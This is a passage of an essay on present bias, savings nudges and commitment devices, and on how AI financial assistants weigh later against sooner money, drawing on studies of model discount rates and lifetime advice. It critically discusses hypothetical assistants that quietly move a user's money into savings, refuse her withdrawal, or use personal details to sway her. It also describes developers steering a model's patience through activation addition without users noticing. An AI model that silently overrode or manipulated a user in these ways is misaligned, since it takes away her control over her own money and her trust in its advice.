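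Britain then raised the minimum total contribution from 2% of salary to 5% in April 2018 and 8% a year later. Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, used bank records to compare workers whose contributions had to rise against those already above the new minimum.

| | US Army civilians | Small British employers | British minimum raised to 8% |
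|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About four years in all | Each month, for 41 months | 19 months in all |
| Extra pension savings | 4.1% of a year's pay | £33 to £39 | £1,247 |
| Part that the worker paid | 1.4% of a year's pay | £13 to £15 | £816 |
| Change in debt, without mortgages | Down 0.6% of a year's pay (margin of error −2.4% to +1.2%) | Up £7 | Up about £250 |
| Defaults and credit scores | No clear change | Slightly better | Not measured |

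(The Army figure for debt also leaves out car loans.)

The Army result is reassuring but imprecise. Beshears and colleagues note in their later study that it can't rule out new debt equal to 83% of what the workers themselves paid in. The Army researchers also found higher balances on foreclosed mortgages at some points after hiring, though they ran so many tests that chance could explain this. The result is also an average, and the default affected some people much more than others. Up to 19% of the new recruits were in the pension only because of automatic enrolment, and those who stayed at 3% for four years gave up 12% of a year's pay.

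Workers at the small British employers took on new debt equal to about half of what they paid in, but after 41 months they were 1.6 percentage points, or 13%, less likely to have defaulted on a loan in the previous six years. The borrowing could also have been sensible, because a worker who opted out lost an employer's contribution of £16 to £19 a month and might reasonably borrow £7 to keep it. Some workers may have borrowed to buy a home, and others may not have noticed that their pay had shrunk. Beshears and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

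When the minimum rose, workers cut their spending by only 34p for every £1 of lost take-home pay. They covered most of the rest by running down their bank balances and borrowing. Choukhmane and Palmer argue that the policy should be judged by how much spending falls. If a worker spends as much as before, the policy has only moved her money around and hasn't corrected her undersaving.

A worker with a β of 0.7 undervalues saving by 30%, and she spends until her last £1 of spending is worth as much to her as £1 of saving. By her long-run judgement, that £1 of saving is worth £1/0.7, or £1.43, so she gains 43p from each £1 she moves from spending to saving. If her pay falls by £100 and she cuts her spending by the full £100, she gains £43. If she cuts it by £34, she gains about £15, before interest on any new debt. The employer's contribution is a separate benefit. A worker with no present bias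 gains nothing from the change in her spending.

Workers with the least money in the bank cut their spending the most, while those with plenty mainly moved savings from one account to another. The cuts fell on things like restaurants and leisure, with no clear change in housing or utilities. Choukhmane and Palmer count these cuts as a success because, in their model, people with little in the bank are also the most likely to be present-biased. But a worker's account may be empty because her hours have fallen, and making her wait to spend her money simply harms her.

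They also simulated whole lifetimes to see who gains from the British policy. Present-biased people gain the equivalent of 1.4% more spending in retirement. Everyone else loses the equivalent of 0.7%, because wages fall and taxes rise to pay for the contributions, and because the policy distorts their saving. The average gain is 0.5%, compared with 0.1% for automatic enrolment without changes to financial incentives. Patient workers therefore pay part of the cost of correcting impatient ones. The gains also depend on judging people's lives by their long-run preferences, which critics of nudging dispute.

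### Reminders

Even a reminder, which seems about as harmless as steering can be, can move a cost instead of removing it. *Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) reports an experiment with users of a Brazilian personal finance app. The trial's registration, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (Medina, 2018), describes 26,069 users who had all recently paid a late fee on a credit card. Over two billing cycles in late 2015, some got messages telling them to set money aside for the card or warning them that payment was due. A control group of about 10,000 got no messages.

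The reminders cut late fees by 14% but raised overdraft fees by 9%, apparently because people were paying the card on time from accounts that didn't have enough money in them. Users who had never or seldom overdrawn paid 15% less in total fees, while those with a history of overdrafts paid 5% more. The reminders therefore harmed the people with the least money to spare, whom the app could have identified from records it already had.

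Ben-David, Mintz and Sade (2020), in *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope With Limited Attention and Reduce Overdraft Fees*, studied a similar platform in the United States and Canada. An algorithm picked out users who were likely to overdraw, and the researchers sent some of them reminders. Overdraft fees fell for the users who got reminders. This supports choosing whom to remind, although Medina's results are a reason to check other fees before counting the whole reduction as a gain.

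Encouraging people to save can work without pushing them into debt. *Do Savings Nudges Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2022) analysed an experiment with 3.1 million bank customers, focusing on the credit-card holders with the largest predicted response. These customers saved 6.1% more, or about $208 a month at US prices, by spending less. But some of them already had card debt and didn't use the new savings to pay it off, although the debt cost them more than the savings earned. They may have kept both to restrain themselves or a partner, since their behaviour fitted a model of this in an earlier version of the study, *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2021).

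Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?*, tested several other nudges on 183,441 British cardholders and found no effect on long-run card debt, with enough data to rule out all but small effects. In *Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024), changing the sign-up options led cardholders to choose larger automatic payments, but they then made fewer payments by hand, so their debt did not change. An assistant that counted how many users agreed to pay more each month would have mistaken this nudge for a success.

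### Savings commitments

Someone who asks to be tied to a plan has consented, so helping her isn't paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, but it can still leave her worse off. John surveyed 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and helped each of them draw up a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees. A randomly chosen half could then open an account that committed them to regular deposits. If a saver fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged a penalty that the saver had set, which went to charity.

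About 27% of those who got the offer accepted, and 55% of those who accepted defaulted, paying a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. The account still looked like a success on average, because even after the penalties, people who got the offer had saved 429 pesos (about $10) more than the control group by the date they had set for their goal. But most of this benefit went to the people who kept to their plans.

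Most clients either stopped depositing immediately or finished their plans. Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well, because random emergencies would have ended some plans early and others late. John thinks many clients chose penalties too small to keep them saving. People who seemed fully aware of their own present bias were less likely to open the account, but those who did open one chose larger penalties and defaulted less. The danger was greatest for people who knew they had a problem but underestimated it. John also considers other explanations, including over-optimism about income and persuasive marketing, which is relevant because someone had come to clients' homes to offer the account.

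Other commitments have similar records. Of the Filipino smokers who deposited money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test, 66% failed and lost an average of 277 pesos. The offer still raised the share of people who quit by three percentage points, and some of those who failed may have been glad they tried. John found one study in which people kept their commitments much more often. There, the stakes were large and people set themselves cautious targets.

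### Two users and a $500 bonus

Last month, a user asked the assistant that manages her money to keep her $500 bonus in savings for a year, even if she later tried to change its mind. Today she wants the money for a weekend away. Last month's request is better evidence of what she wants for herself than any theory about an inner rational agent, and it gave the assistant her consent to hold the money. But she has now withdrawn that consent. One can argue that last month's consent no longer counts, or that she asked for help precisely so that a request like today's wouldn't count.

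The right response depends partly on what she agreed to. If she asked for a reminder, the assistant should remind her and then release the money. If she agreed to a two-day delay, making her wait two days follows her own instruction. Refusing for the rest of the year is much harder to justify unless she clearly asked for that and said what would count as an exception. Even then, her consent doesn't guarantee that the commitment will help her, since John's clients also consented and most of those who opened the account lost money by it.

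Exceptions are also worth a lot to the user who foresaw her own present bias. Locking in the $650 was worth about $78 to her, but a 10% risk of an expensive emergency removed most of that value. If the lock opened for any bill she could show, it would still be worth about $70. So if she says her car has broken down and she needs it for work, the assistant should let her have the money. If nothing has changed since last month, the assistant can say so and hold her to the delay she chose.

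Another user gets the same bonus and wants the same weekend away, but has never asked anyone to hold her to a plan. The assistant has seen her spend three bonuses like this and suspects that she will regret it. She may, or she may prefer weekends away to savings. She has made no plan of her own, so the phrase "as judged by themselves" has little to refer to. If the assistant quietly moved the money into savings and she later said she was pleased, that would prove little, because she might have been just as pleased with the weekend, as Mary would have been with either health plan.

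Whatever its developer's rules on paternalism, the assistant can tell this user what the money would earn and ask whether she would like a savings plan. If she says yes, it has her consent for next time; if she says no, it should transfer the money. Sometimes the assistant has to set a default before it can ask her, as when an offer of $500 now or $650 in a year expires overnight. It should then risk the less harmful mistake, which means taking the $500 for a user who might otherwise be stuck with a payday loan.

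## What AI assistants now recommend

Today's language models would probably choose the $650 if they had no information about the user. They choose to wait even for returns far below 30%, and their lifetime financial advice is more patient than standard economic theory can easily justify.

### Choosing for an unknown user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and to explain their choice. They told the models nothing about the user. The delays were one month, six months, one year and five years, and for the one-year delay the later sum ranged from $101 to $120. They asked each model each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, then found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's answers.

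Across all four delays, the rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six of the models give an idea of the spread:

| Model | One-month delay | One-year delay | Five-year delay | All delays | Sum it would wait a year for instead of $500, to the nearest $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | $520 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | $520 |
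| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | $530 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | $530 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | $560 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | $550 |

At these rates, all 16 models would wait for the $650. This is an extrapolation, because the one-year offers went no higher than 20% above the immediate sum, and a model may treat $500 differently from $100. The models came out between May 2024 and November 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

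People are much less patient. In the 53-country data on mortality and discounting, the average implied interest rate was about 117%. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found that GPT-4 discounted later rewards considerably more than people did, and that GPT-3.5 prioritized getting a reward early over everything else. The two studies used different questions, but models seem to have gone from less patient than people to far more patient in about three years.

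A discount rate of around 5% is right for a user who can save and borrow freely at 5%, however impatient she is. Most of the models therefore choose as though the user had a bank account, good credit and a payer who never defaults.

In one of its 20 attempts at the question, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, although waiting would have earned a return of about 60% a year. Its stated reasons were that cash helps with emergencies, that the payer might default and that $5 isn't worth the bother of waiting. The response also included the caveat "in the absence of knowledge regarding your specific financial cushion". The stated reasons may not be what produced the choice, but they would be good reasons for a user with no savings and poor ones for a user with $10,000 in the bank.

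### Consistent answers and different users

Fish and colleagues also scored each model's reliability, meaning how closely its choices matched those of someone who always applies a single interest rate. A perfect score is 1. Fifteen of the 16 models scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher.

A high score shows that a model has a stable tendency, but not that the tendency suits the person it is choosing for. Suppose a model always applies a rate of 5%, so it waits a year for anything above about $525 instead of taking $500 now, and three users ask it to choose for them. The 5% rate suits the first, who has savings and a reliable payer. The second, Dora, thinks there is a 70% chance that the payer will keep its promises, so she needs at least $752 to make waiting worthwhile. The third would have to carry a payday loan all year, so she should take the $500 unless waiting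 would bring her at least $2,450.

When offered $650, the model chooses waiting for all three users. It is perfectly consistent, but its choice is wrong for two of them. A model that chose correctly for all three would look inconsistent to a researcher who pooled its answers without knowing who the users were.

Consistency can even be a sign that a model's answers don't depend on the user. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on a list of choices between small sums of money at different dates, with instructions to play various characters. Grok-3 and one of Google's Gemma models gave the same answer in every trial, whichever character they were told to play.

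The models in *EconEvals* can apply a different interest rate if the prompt states it. When Fish and colleagues specified a rate between 1% and 20% that the user's choices should match, the 15 models they tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time on average, even though the sums were deliberately set close to the break-even point. But hardly anyone knows their own implied interest rate, and a user like Dora would need a rate well above 20%.

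Fish and colleagues also told six of the models the user's name, using 36 names typical of Black and white American men and women. The choice of model explained 98% of the variation in interest rates, and the name had no significant effect overall. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which treated men's and women's names differently. It is good that names make little difference, but this result doesn't show whether the models would respond as they should to a user's debt or illness.

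The researchers warn that a model may default to its own tendencies when a user hasn't fully described what she wants. This is a particular problem if she assumes the model chooses as she would.

### Advice over a lifetime

People more often ask an assistant for advice than let it choose for them, and they usually tell it something about themselves. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write the prompts they would use. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest their savings. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount. Nearly half of the participants had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

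The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, with pay rises, job losses, investment returns and a risk of death that grows with age. Each year, they assigned every simulated person a prompt written by someone in a similar position, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered it, and a second model turned the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulated people followed this advice exactly, and what they had left determined where they started the next year.

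Most people would be closer to the broad recommendations of economic theory if they followed the AI assistants' advice. In every age group, more than 20% of the real participants had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. When the advice was followed in a simulation, almost everyone had more than that by age 30. The simulated participants also held more diversified share funds and reduced their share of risky investments from middle age.

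But the advice implied extreme patience. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated that a person in the standard model would need a δ of 1.034 to save as much as GPT-5.2 recommended. A δ above 1 means caring more about the future than the present. At 1.034, a given amount of satisfaction at 65 counts 2.7 times as much as the same amount at 35. The estimates were 1.032 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash.

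This is consistent with the 5% interest rates in *EconEvals*. Those are returns on money, and even someone who cares equally about every year of her life should ask for 5% to wait if her bank pays 5%. The δ here applies to satisfaction, after accounting for what savings earn and the risk of death.

Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the extra patience may be a form of paternalism. If people usually save less than an adviser tells them to, the adviser might deliberately recommend too much. This could help a user who saves half of the recommended amount, but a user who follows the advice fully would go without things for no good reason. The models may not be recommending high rates on purpose, though. GPT-5.2 often gave round numbers, and 31% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%.

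One participant, a 25-year-old earning about $75,000, wanted to go out more but struggled to justify spending. The simulation paired this prompt with a 26-year-old who had $24,380 in savings and an after-tax income of $62,223. GPT-5.2 suggested putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun, to be spent or saved for a bigger treat. It also suggested investing 15% to 25% of gross pay. Although the advice encouraged some spending, when converted into dollars it still had the simulated person saving $17,845, or 29% of their take-home pay.

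### Savings that people don't get to use

The advice was least helpful after a job loss, when people most needed their savings. Income in the simulation fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about half too, even for people with plenty of savings. In the standard model, spending barely falls, because covering such gaps is one of the main reasons to save.

Suppose an unemployed user normally spends $40,000 a year, has $60,000 saved and expects to find work within a year. Cutting her spending to $20,000 would protect her savings, but each dollar she left in the bank would be worth twice as much to her now as it will be once she is working again. This uses the same assumptions as the example of the user whose client paid her late. People who lose their jobs do cut their spending sharply, but many have no savings to draw on.

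GPT-5.2 was similarly cautious about retirement. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb among financial advisers. In the standard model almost nobody withdraws so little. A fixed percentage also ignores the rising risk of death, which is a reason to spend faster with age.

To test whether the short prompts caused these results, Choukhmane and colleagues added the missing facts about each person's age, income, job and savings to the participants' own prompts, and asked for dollar figures directly. GPT-5.2 then relied a little less on round numbers, but the cut in spending after a job loss was nearly the same.

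The researchers' own prompt changed the model's advice more than facts alone had. It contained the same kinds of facts, along with expected investment returns, the rules on taxes and state pensions, and instructions to act as a professional adviser, plan for the person's whole life and serve their best interests. The estimated δ fell to 0.99, retirees drew more from their savings, and the cut in spending after a job loss became smaller and shorter, though it was still larger than in the standard model. Since facts alone had changed little, most of the improvement must have come from the instructions and the stated assumptions. An ordinary user is unlikely to write such instructions, though a developer could.

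GPT-5.2 did adjust its advice to some details in the prompts. When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, GPT-5.2 recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower, or $5,000 a year less for someone with $50,000 in take-home pay. When a prompt mentioned inflation or a recession, the recommended rate was about four points higher. These comparisons are fairly good evidence that the details affected the advice, because each simulated person got one of several prompts at random. But people who mention hardship may also write differently in other ways.

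The advice also depends partly on chance. When the researchers submitted the same prompt five times, the recommended spending for the year typically varied by about $3,200 (one standard deviation).

Nobody in the simulation could borrow, so the study can't show what a model would tell someone with a payday loan. It also had too few participants from the lowest income groups, whose reasons for impatience are often the strongest. The simulated people always followed the advice, so the results describe what would happen if people did so, but don't measure whether they do.

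### Deadlines, discomfort and disasters

Rios-Sialer and colleagues, whose questionnaire showed models discounting less steeply than people, also tested whether models consider deadlines, such as an eviction date. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and specified when the result would matter. If that date was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

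A small open model with 4 billion parameters chose the later payment about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was presented first. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. Some of the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer time horizons. The best models can therefore use a clearly stated deadline, but a user may only hint at one, for example by mentioning that her landlord is getting impatient.

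Waiting can also be inconvenient, and models differ widely in how much money they require to accept that inconvenience for a user. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on such decisions. For an extra hour in a waiting room, on a day when the user had nothing else to do, Gemini 2.0 Flash would accept €0.20, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required about €11. For an extra hour without food, the amounts ranged from under €0.10 to more than €52.

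The wording also affected the price. When the researchers rewrote the waiting-room question as if the user were asking it, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, but Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. In Chinese, Llama 3.3 rejected even €1,000, though its price in English was less than €1. These are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. But no single price could be right for every user, because an hour's wait is harder on a parent with a baby at home than on someone with a good book.

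Some models also turned down money for waiting zero minutes and, when asked why, often answered that the offer was suspicious. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's mention of possible default is another sign that models make assumptions about a payer they have been told nothing about.

In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, became more impatient when their instructions described a national disaster with scarce resources and an uncertain future. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe had no effect on any of them. But the researchers asked the models to play people in these situations rather than advise them, and the stakes were about 20 cents.

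None of these studies gave a model the same offer while varying the user's risk of death, the stability of her income or her trust in the payer. They therefore don't show whether an assistant would advise a dying user to take the $500, or whether it would tell Dora to wait.

### Who sets a model's patience

Mazyaki and colleagues tried to change how patient models are by telling them to be future-oriented or present-oriented. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted almost as far as the test allowed. The other ten models shifted much less, and some, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction.

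A more powerful method is to change a model's internal activity while it answers. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed short-term answers, such as what a team could deliver in 30 days, and long-term ones, such as where the team wanted to be in ten years. They averaged the numbers for each kind of answer and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one. They could then add this difference to the model's activity to make it more patient, or subtract it to make it less patient.

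They then asked, as a user might, whether to take one sum now or a larger one later, with delays from an hour to ten years:

| Change to the model | Average multiple of the immediate sum it needed to recommend waiting | Share of answers that recommended waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push toward the short term | 8.3 | 36% |
| None | 2.7 | 55% |
| Strong push toward the long term | 1.1 | 80% |

To accept a ten-year delay, the short-term version needed a later payment more than 56 times as large as the long-term version did. The multiples are rough because the later sums jumped from two to five, ten and a hundred times the immediate one. The strongest pushes were very large compared with the model's normal activity. Pushes of the same size in random directions had much smaller and less consistent effects, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

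The model almost never answered that the choice depended on the user's situation (0.15% of responses across all conditions). The researchers had asked for an answer in just a few words, which discourages qualifications, but a short answer such as "depends on your debts" would still have fit.

A developer could therefore make an assistant recommend waiting more often without its users noticing, so developers' aims matter. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. It doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. In its Model Spec, as revised in 2025, OpenAI tells its models to speak up when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader, long-term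 goals, and then to respect her wishes without imposing their own idea of what is good for her.

Both companies thus reject the hard paternalism of overriding an informed choice, and either set of rules would let an assistant tell a user that waiting earns 30%. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a short-term impulse or a long-term goal. If the assistant assumes that wanting $500 now is an impulse, concern for the user's long-term interests gives it a reason to argue with her. But if she needs the money to keep her home, taking it now serves those interests. An assistant can follow its developer's rules in good faith and still give her bad advice if it misunderstands her situation.

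### An assistant can make its user less patient

Consulting an AI may also make a wait feel longer. In *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that people judged delays to be longer, and chose less patiently, when their adviser was an AI instead of a human. They argue that people associate AI with fast processing and that thinking about speed makes a delay seem longer.

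In the first experiment described in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice from either a chatbot or a human travel specialist. They then chose between a $30 rebate immediately and $35 in four weeks. Those with the chatbot were more likely to take the $30, and said that four weeks felt further away.

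The effect disappeared when participants learned that the AI took extra time to analyse the data carefully, when its advice arrived instantly, and when the offer gave a calendar date instead of a length of time. An assistant could therefore avoid the problem simply by giving dates.

Li and colleagues also looked at car loans from 2022. Borrowers who used LendingTree, a website whose algorithm selects loan offers, took shorter loans than the industry average, after the researchers adjusted for credit scores. This fits the theory, because a long run of repayments would seem even longer. But people who shop for loans online may simply be more eager to get out of debt.

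If the effect holds for everyday use, an assistant that recommends the $650 may also make the year's wait feel longer. A user who then takes the $500 hasn't necessarily revealed anything about her finances or self-control, since she might have waited if a person had given her the same advice.

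## How an assistant could check before it advises waiting

A user who asks whether to take $500 now or $650 in a year usually knows her own debts and savings and has some idea of whether the payer is reliable. The assistant knows none of this unless she has mentioned it, and the quickest way to find out is to ask her. It could do so in four steps:

1. Answer the question she asked.
2. Tell her what waiting earns, which is $150, or 30%.
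3. Ask the one or two questions most likely to change the advice.
4. Give advice that depends on her answers, and say how it depends on them.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, though researchers have tried some of its parts on other tasks. It is an inference from the evidence about why people take the sooner reward.

An assistant can check for most of the good reasons to take the $500 by asking three questions: whether the payer will pay, what the user owes before the later payment is due, and what it would cost her to borrow the money instead. It can skip any she has already answered. It doesn't need to ask whether she is impulsive, because knowing that wouldn't help it work out which payment is better for her.

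### Two users, opposite advice

Suppose Ines and Ruth each ask which payment to take. The assistant gives both the same first reply: "Waiting earns you $150, or 30%, far more than a savings account would. I'd wait if you trust the payer and can manage without the $500. Is anything due before then, and what would it cost you to borrow the money?"

Ines answers that she has $4,000 saved, nothing due, and a university as the payer. The assistant tells her to wait.

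Ruth trusts the payer too, but her rent is due on Friday. The only lender who will accept her charges $75 every two weeks on a $500 loan, and she would need twelve weeks to repay it. "Then I'd take the $500," the assistant replies. "That loan would cost you $450, three times what you'd gain by waiting. If you can find someone who'll lend at 20% a year, you'd do better to wait, because the interest would be only $100." Ruth may find the last sentence more useful than the recommendation, because she learns from it what would change the advice.

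Waiting for users to volunteer such facts does not seem to be enough. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected three leading models' answers to common questions about money and health, and had another model rate the safety of the advice. Without any information about the user, the rater scored the advice about 5 out of 7, or "safe". It scored the same advice about 3 when told that the user was highly vulnerable, with several problems such as debt, isolation and illness.

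They then added to each question up to five facts that people said they would be likely to mention. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still a point below what a rater who knew nothing about the user would give. No human experts checked the ratings, so the gap is more believable than its exact size. Professionals ranked mostly the same facts as the most relevant, so the problem wasn't simply that users planned to mention the wrong things.

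Models also tend to overlook what they haven't heard. Litvak and Leqi (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, gave five models a list of six areas of a user's life, each marked as unknown. One covered the people who depend on her and how long her money would last. Across 30 requests for advice, the list roughly doubled the number of relevant missing facts that the models raised. Harmful advice fell from 16.3% to 2.0% of replies for DeepSeek V3, but only from 14.3% to 10.3% for Qwen3-235B. (The users were invented and another model did the judging.)

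When the models had stored facts about a user but no list, all five raised fewer missing facts than when they had no information about the user. An assistant that remembers Ruth's salary may therefore be less likely to ask about her rent. The models also made up details about the user in 3.7% to 11.7% of replies, compared with 1% or less without stored facts.

Litvak and Leqi emphasize facts that could make otherwise reasonable advice unsafe, such as a heart condition in someone who wants to train for a marathon. Ruth's loan is an example, and the assistant should use its one or two questions to find such facts.

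### Whether to push, ask or say nothing

An assistant that suspects present bias might want to push, meaning to argue for waiting without first finding out about the user's circumstances. Let p be the chance that her impatience is justified. If it isn't, waiting brings her a gain G. If it is, waiting does her a net harm H. Pushing is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p) × G > p × H

Here G is $150. In the justified case, represented by Ruth's situation, waiting means paying six loan fees of $75, or $450, and getting $150 back, so H is $300. The assistant should then push only if p is below one third. Even if it is 60% sure that a user is making a mistake, pushing costs the user $30 on average (0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 300).

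Saying nothing isn't free either, because a user like Ines may take the $500 and miss out on $150. If the assistant asks first, it can recommend waiting only to those who would gain. The table shows the average benefit of each policy, compared with leaving the user to take the $500:

| Chance that her impatience is justified | Push | Say nothing | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $105 | $0 | $133 |
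| One third | $0 | $0 | $98 |
| 60% | −$120 | $0 | $58 |
| 90% | −$255 | $0 | $13 |

The last column counts the user's time as a cost of $2 and assumes that she answers accurately. If one user in ten instead gave an answer that led to the wrong advice, asking would still be the best policy whenever p is between about 6% and 81%. Outside that range, the assistant would be sure enough of the user's situation to advise her without asking.

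The dollar figures are illustrative, but the method is standard decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as how much better the expected result is when the system acts after hearing the answer instead of acting now. The system asks only if that value exceeds the burden on the user. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

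The assistant can use the same calculation to choose which question to ask first. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a user is in Ruth's position, and otherwise expects her to gain $150 by waiting. Asking about loans is worth $60, because it avoids a 20% chance of a $300 harm. Suppose instead that the only worry is a 20% chance that the payer keeps 70% of its promises. Waiting for such a payer loses $45 on average, so asking about the payer is worth only $9. But if there is a 20% chance that the payer is a fraud who will pay nothing, asking about the payer is worth $100, and the assistant should ask that first.

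This differs from asking whatever would teach the assistant most about the user, since Ruth's age and profession would reveal a good deal about her without affecting the advice. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of systems that simply try to reduce uncertainty in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. On a set of household tasks, their system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort settings, so raising the setting alone may not produce an assistant that checks before it advises.

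Those users were simulated. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 76 people who were trying to recreate a picture with an image generator. An assistant trained to ask about the missing details that would matter most helped people match the picture more closely than the untrained version did, with fewer questions and in less time. The stakes were low, but the result is good evidence that an assistant can learn to ask better questions without asking more.

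### Privacy and tiresome questions

Some users won't want to discuss their debts with an assistant, and they shouldn't have to. The assistant's first reply to Ruth already said when waiting makes sense, so she could have applied that to her own situation without telling it anything. The assistant could also ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Would covering the $500 for a year cost you more than $150?" Her answer would reveal neither her income nor what she owes. But Ruth would have to add up the loan fees herself, and some borrowers will get that wrong.

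People may be more candid with an assistant than with a human adviser. Vereckey, in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. Most participants preferred a human adviser, but not when they would have to admit to something like frivolous spending. If people disclose more, the assistant's developer has more private information to protect. Eric So argues that companies must be open about how they use clients' data, because clients who fear that a person will read their answers lose the advantage of telling a machine.

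An assistant could also use this information to manipulate her. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) examines whether personal framing can change people's decisions even if the recommendation stays the same. An assistant that learns Ruth has a daughter could mention the daughter while urging Ruth to save. It would be better to use Ruth's answers only to work out which payment suits her, and to mention her daughter only if she is relevant to the choice.

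To avoid tiring the user, the assistant should ask fewer questions when less is at stake. If the choice were between $5 now and $6.50 in a year, a question could gain the user at most $1.50, less than the $2 worth of time it takes.

### Guessing instead of asking

Inferring poverty or illness from how a user writes is a bad substitute for asking. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open models to see what the models inferred about users from stereotypes. In one script, the user's friends joke that she is lazy, a stereotype about people of low social status. All three models inferred users' characteristics from such cues, most clearly for gender and race. For some groups, they did so even when the user had said at the start that she belonged to a different one.

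All three models almost always kept track of a user's stated socio-economic status in conversations without stereotyped content. Ruth's answer to a question is therefore safer to use than a guess about "someone like her".

Guesses about a user can also affect advice about money. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found only slight bias when models answered knowledge questions from different kinds of people, but stronger bias when they gave advice about salaries. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 33 of 40 invented users got a narrower range of suggestions when the model had their profile, and the suggestions it left out for each group followed familiar stereotypes. When one user asked what a balance sheet was, the reply mentioned her money worries, lost sleep and new baby.

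Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The woman's label lowered the share of savings that GPT-5.2 recommended putting into diversified share funds by about half a percentage point, which is a small effect. Labels for race had essentially no effect. In Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane says the model may be making a reasonable inference about men's and women's circumstances, but should ideally tell the user that it is doing so.

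An assistant should probably state its guess about why a user is impatient and ask whether it's right. If a user writes that her landlord is losing patience, the assistant can say, "It sounds as though you're behind on rent. Is that right?" She can then correct a wrong guess, which she can't do if the assistant silently changes its advice.

### Users who make excuses

A user who simply wants the money may claim that she needs it for a bill. It is somewhat reassuring that in So's third experiment, participants describing an embarrassing problem of their own tried to justify themselves 33% of the time to a human adviser but only 15% of the time to an AI. People may still deceive themselves, which is another reason to ask for the amount and date of the bill.

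The assistant should still usually take the user's word, because disbelieving a true excuse costs her $300, twice as much as believing a false one. Suppose that p is one third before she answers, that nine in ten users with a loan like Ruth's mention it, and that as many as half of the others would invent one. Then 47% of those who mention a loan are telling the truth. That is well above the one-third threshold, so pushing them to wait would do more harm than good.

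### Flattery, and when to be firm

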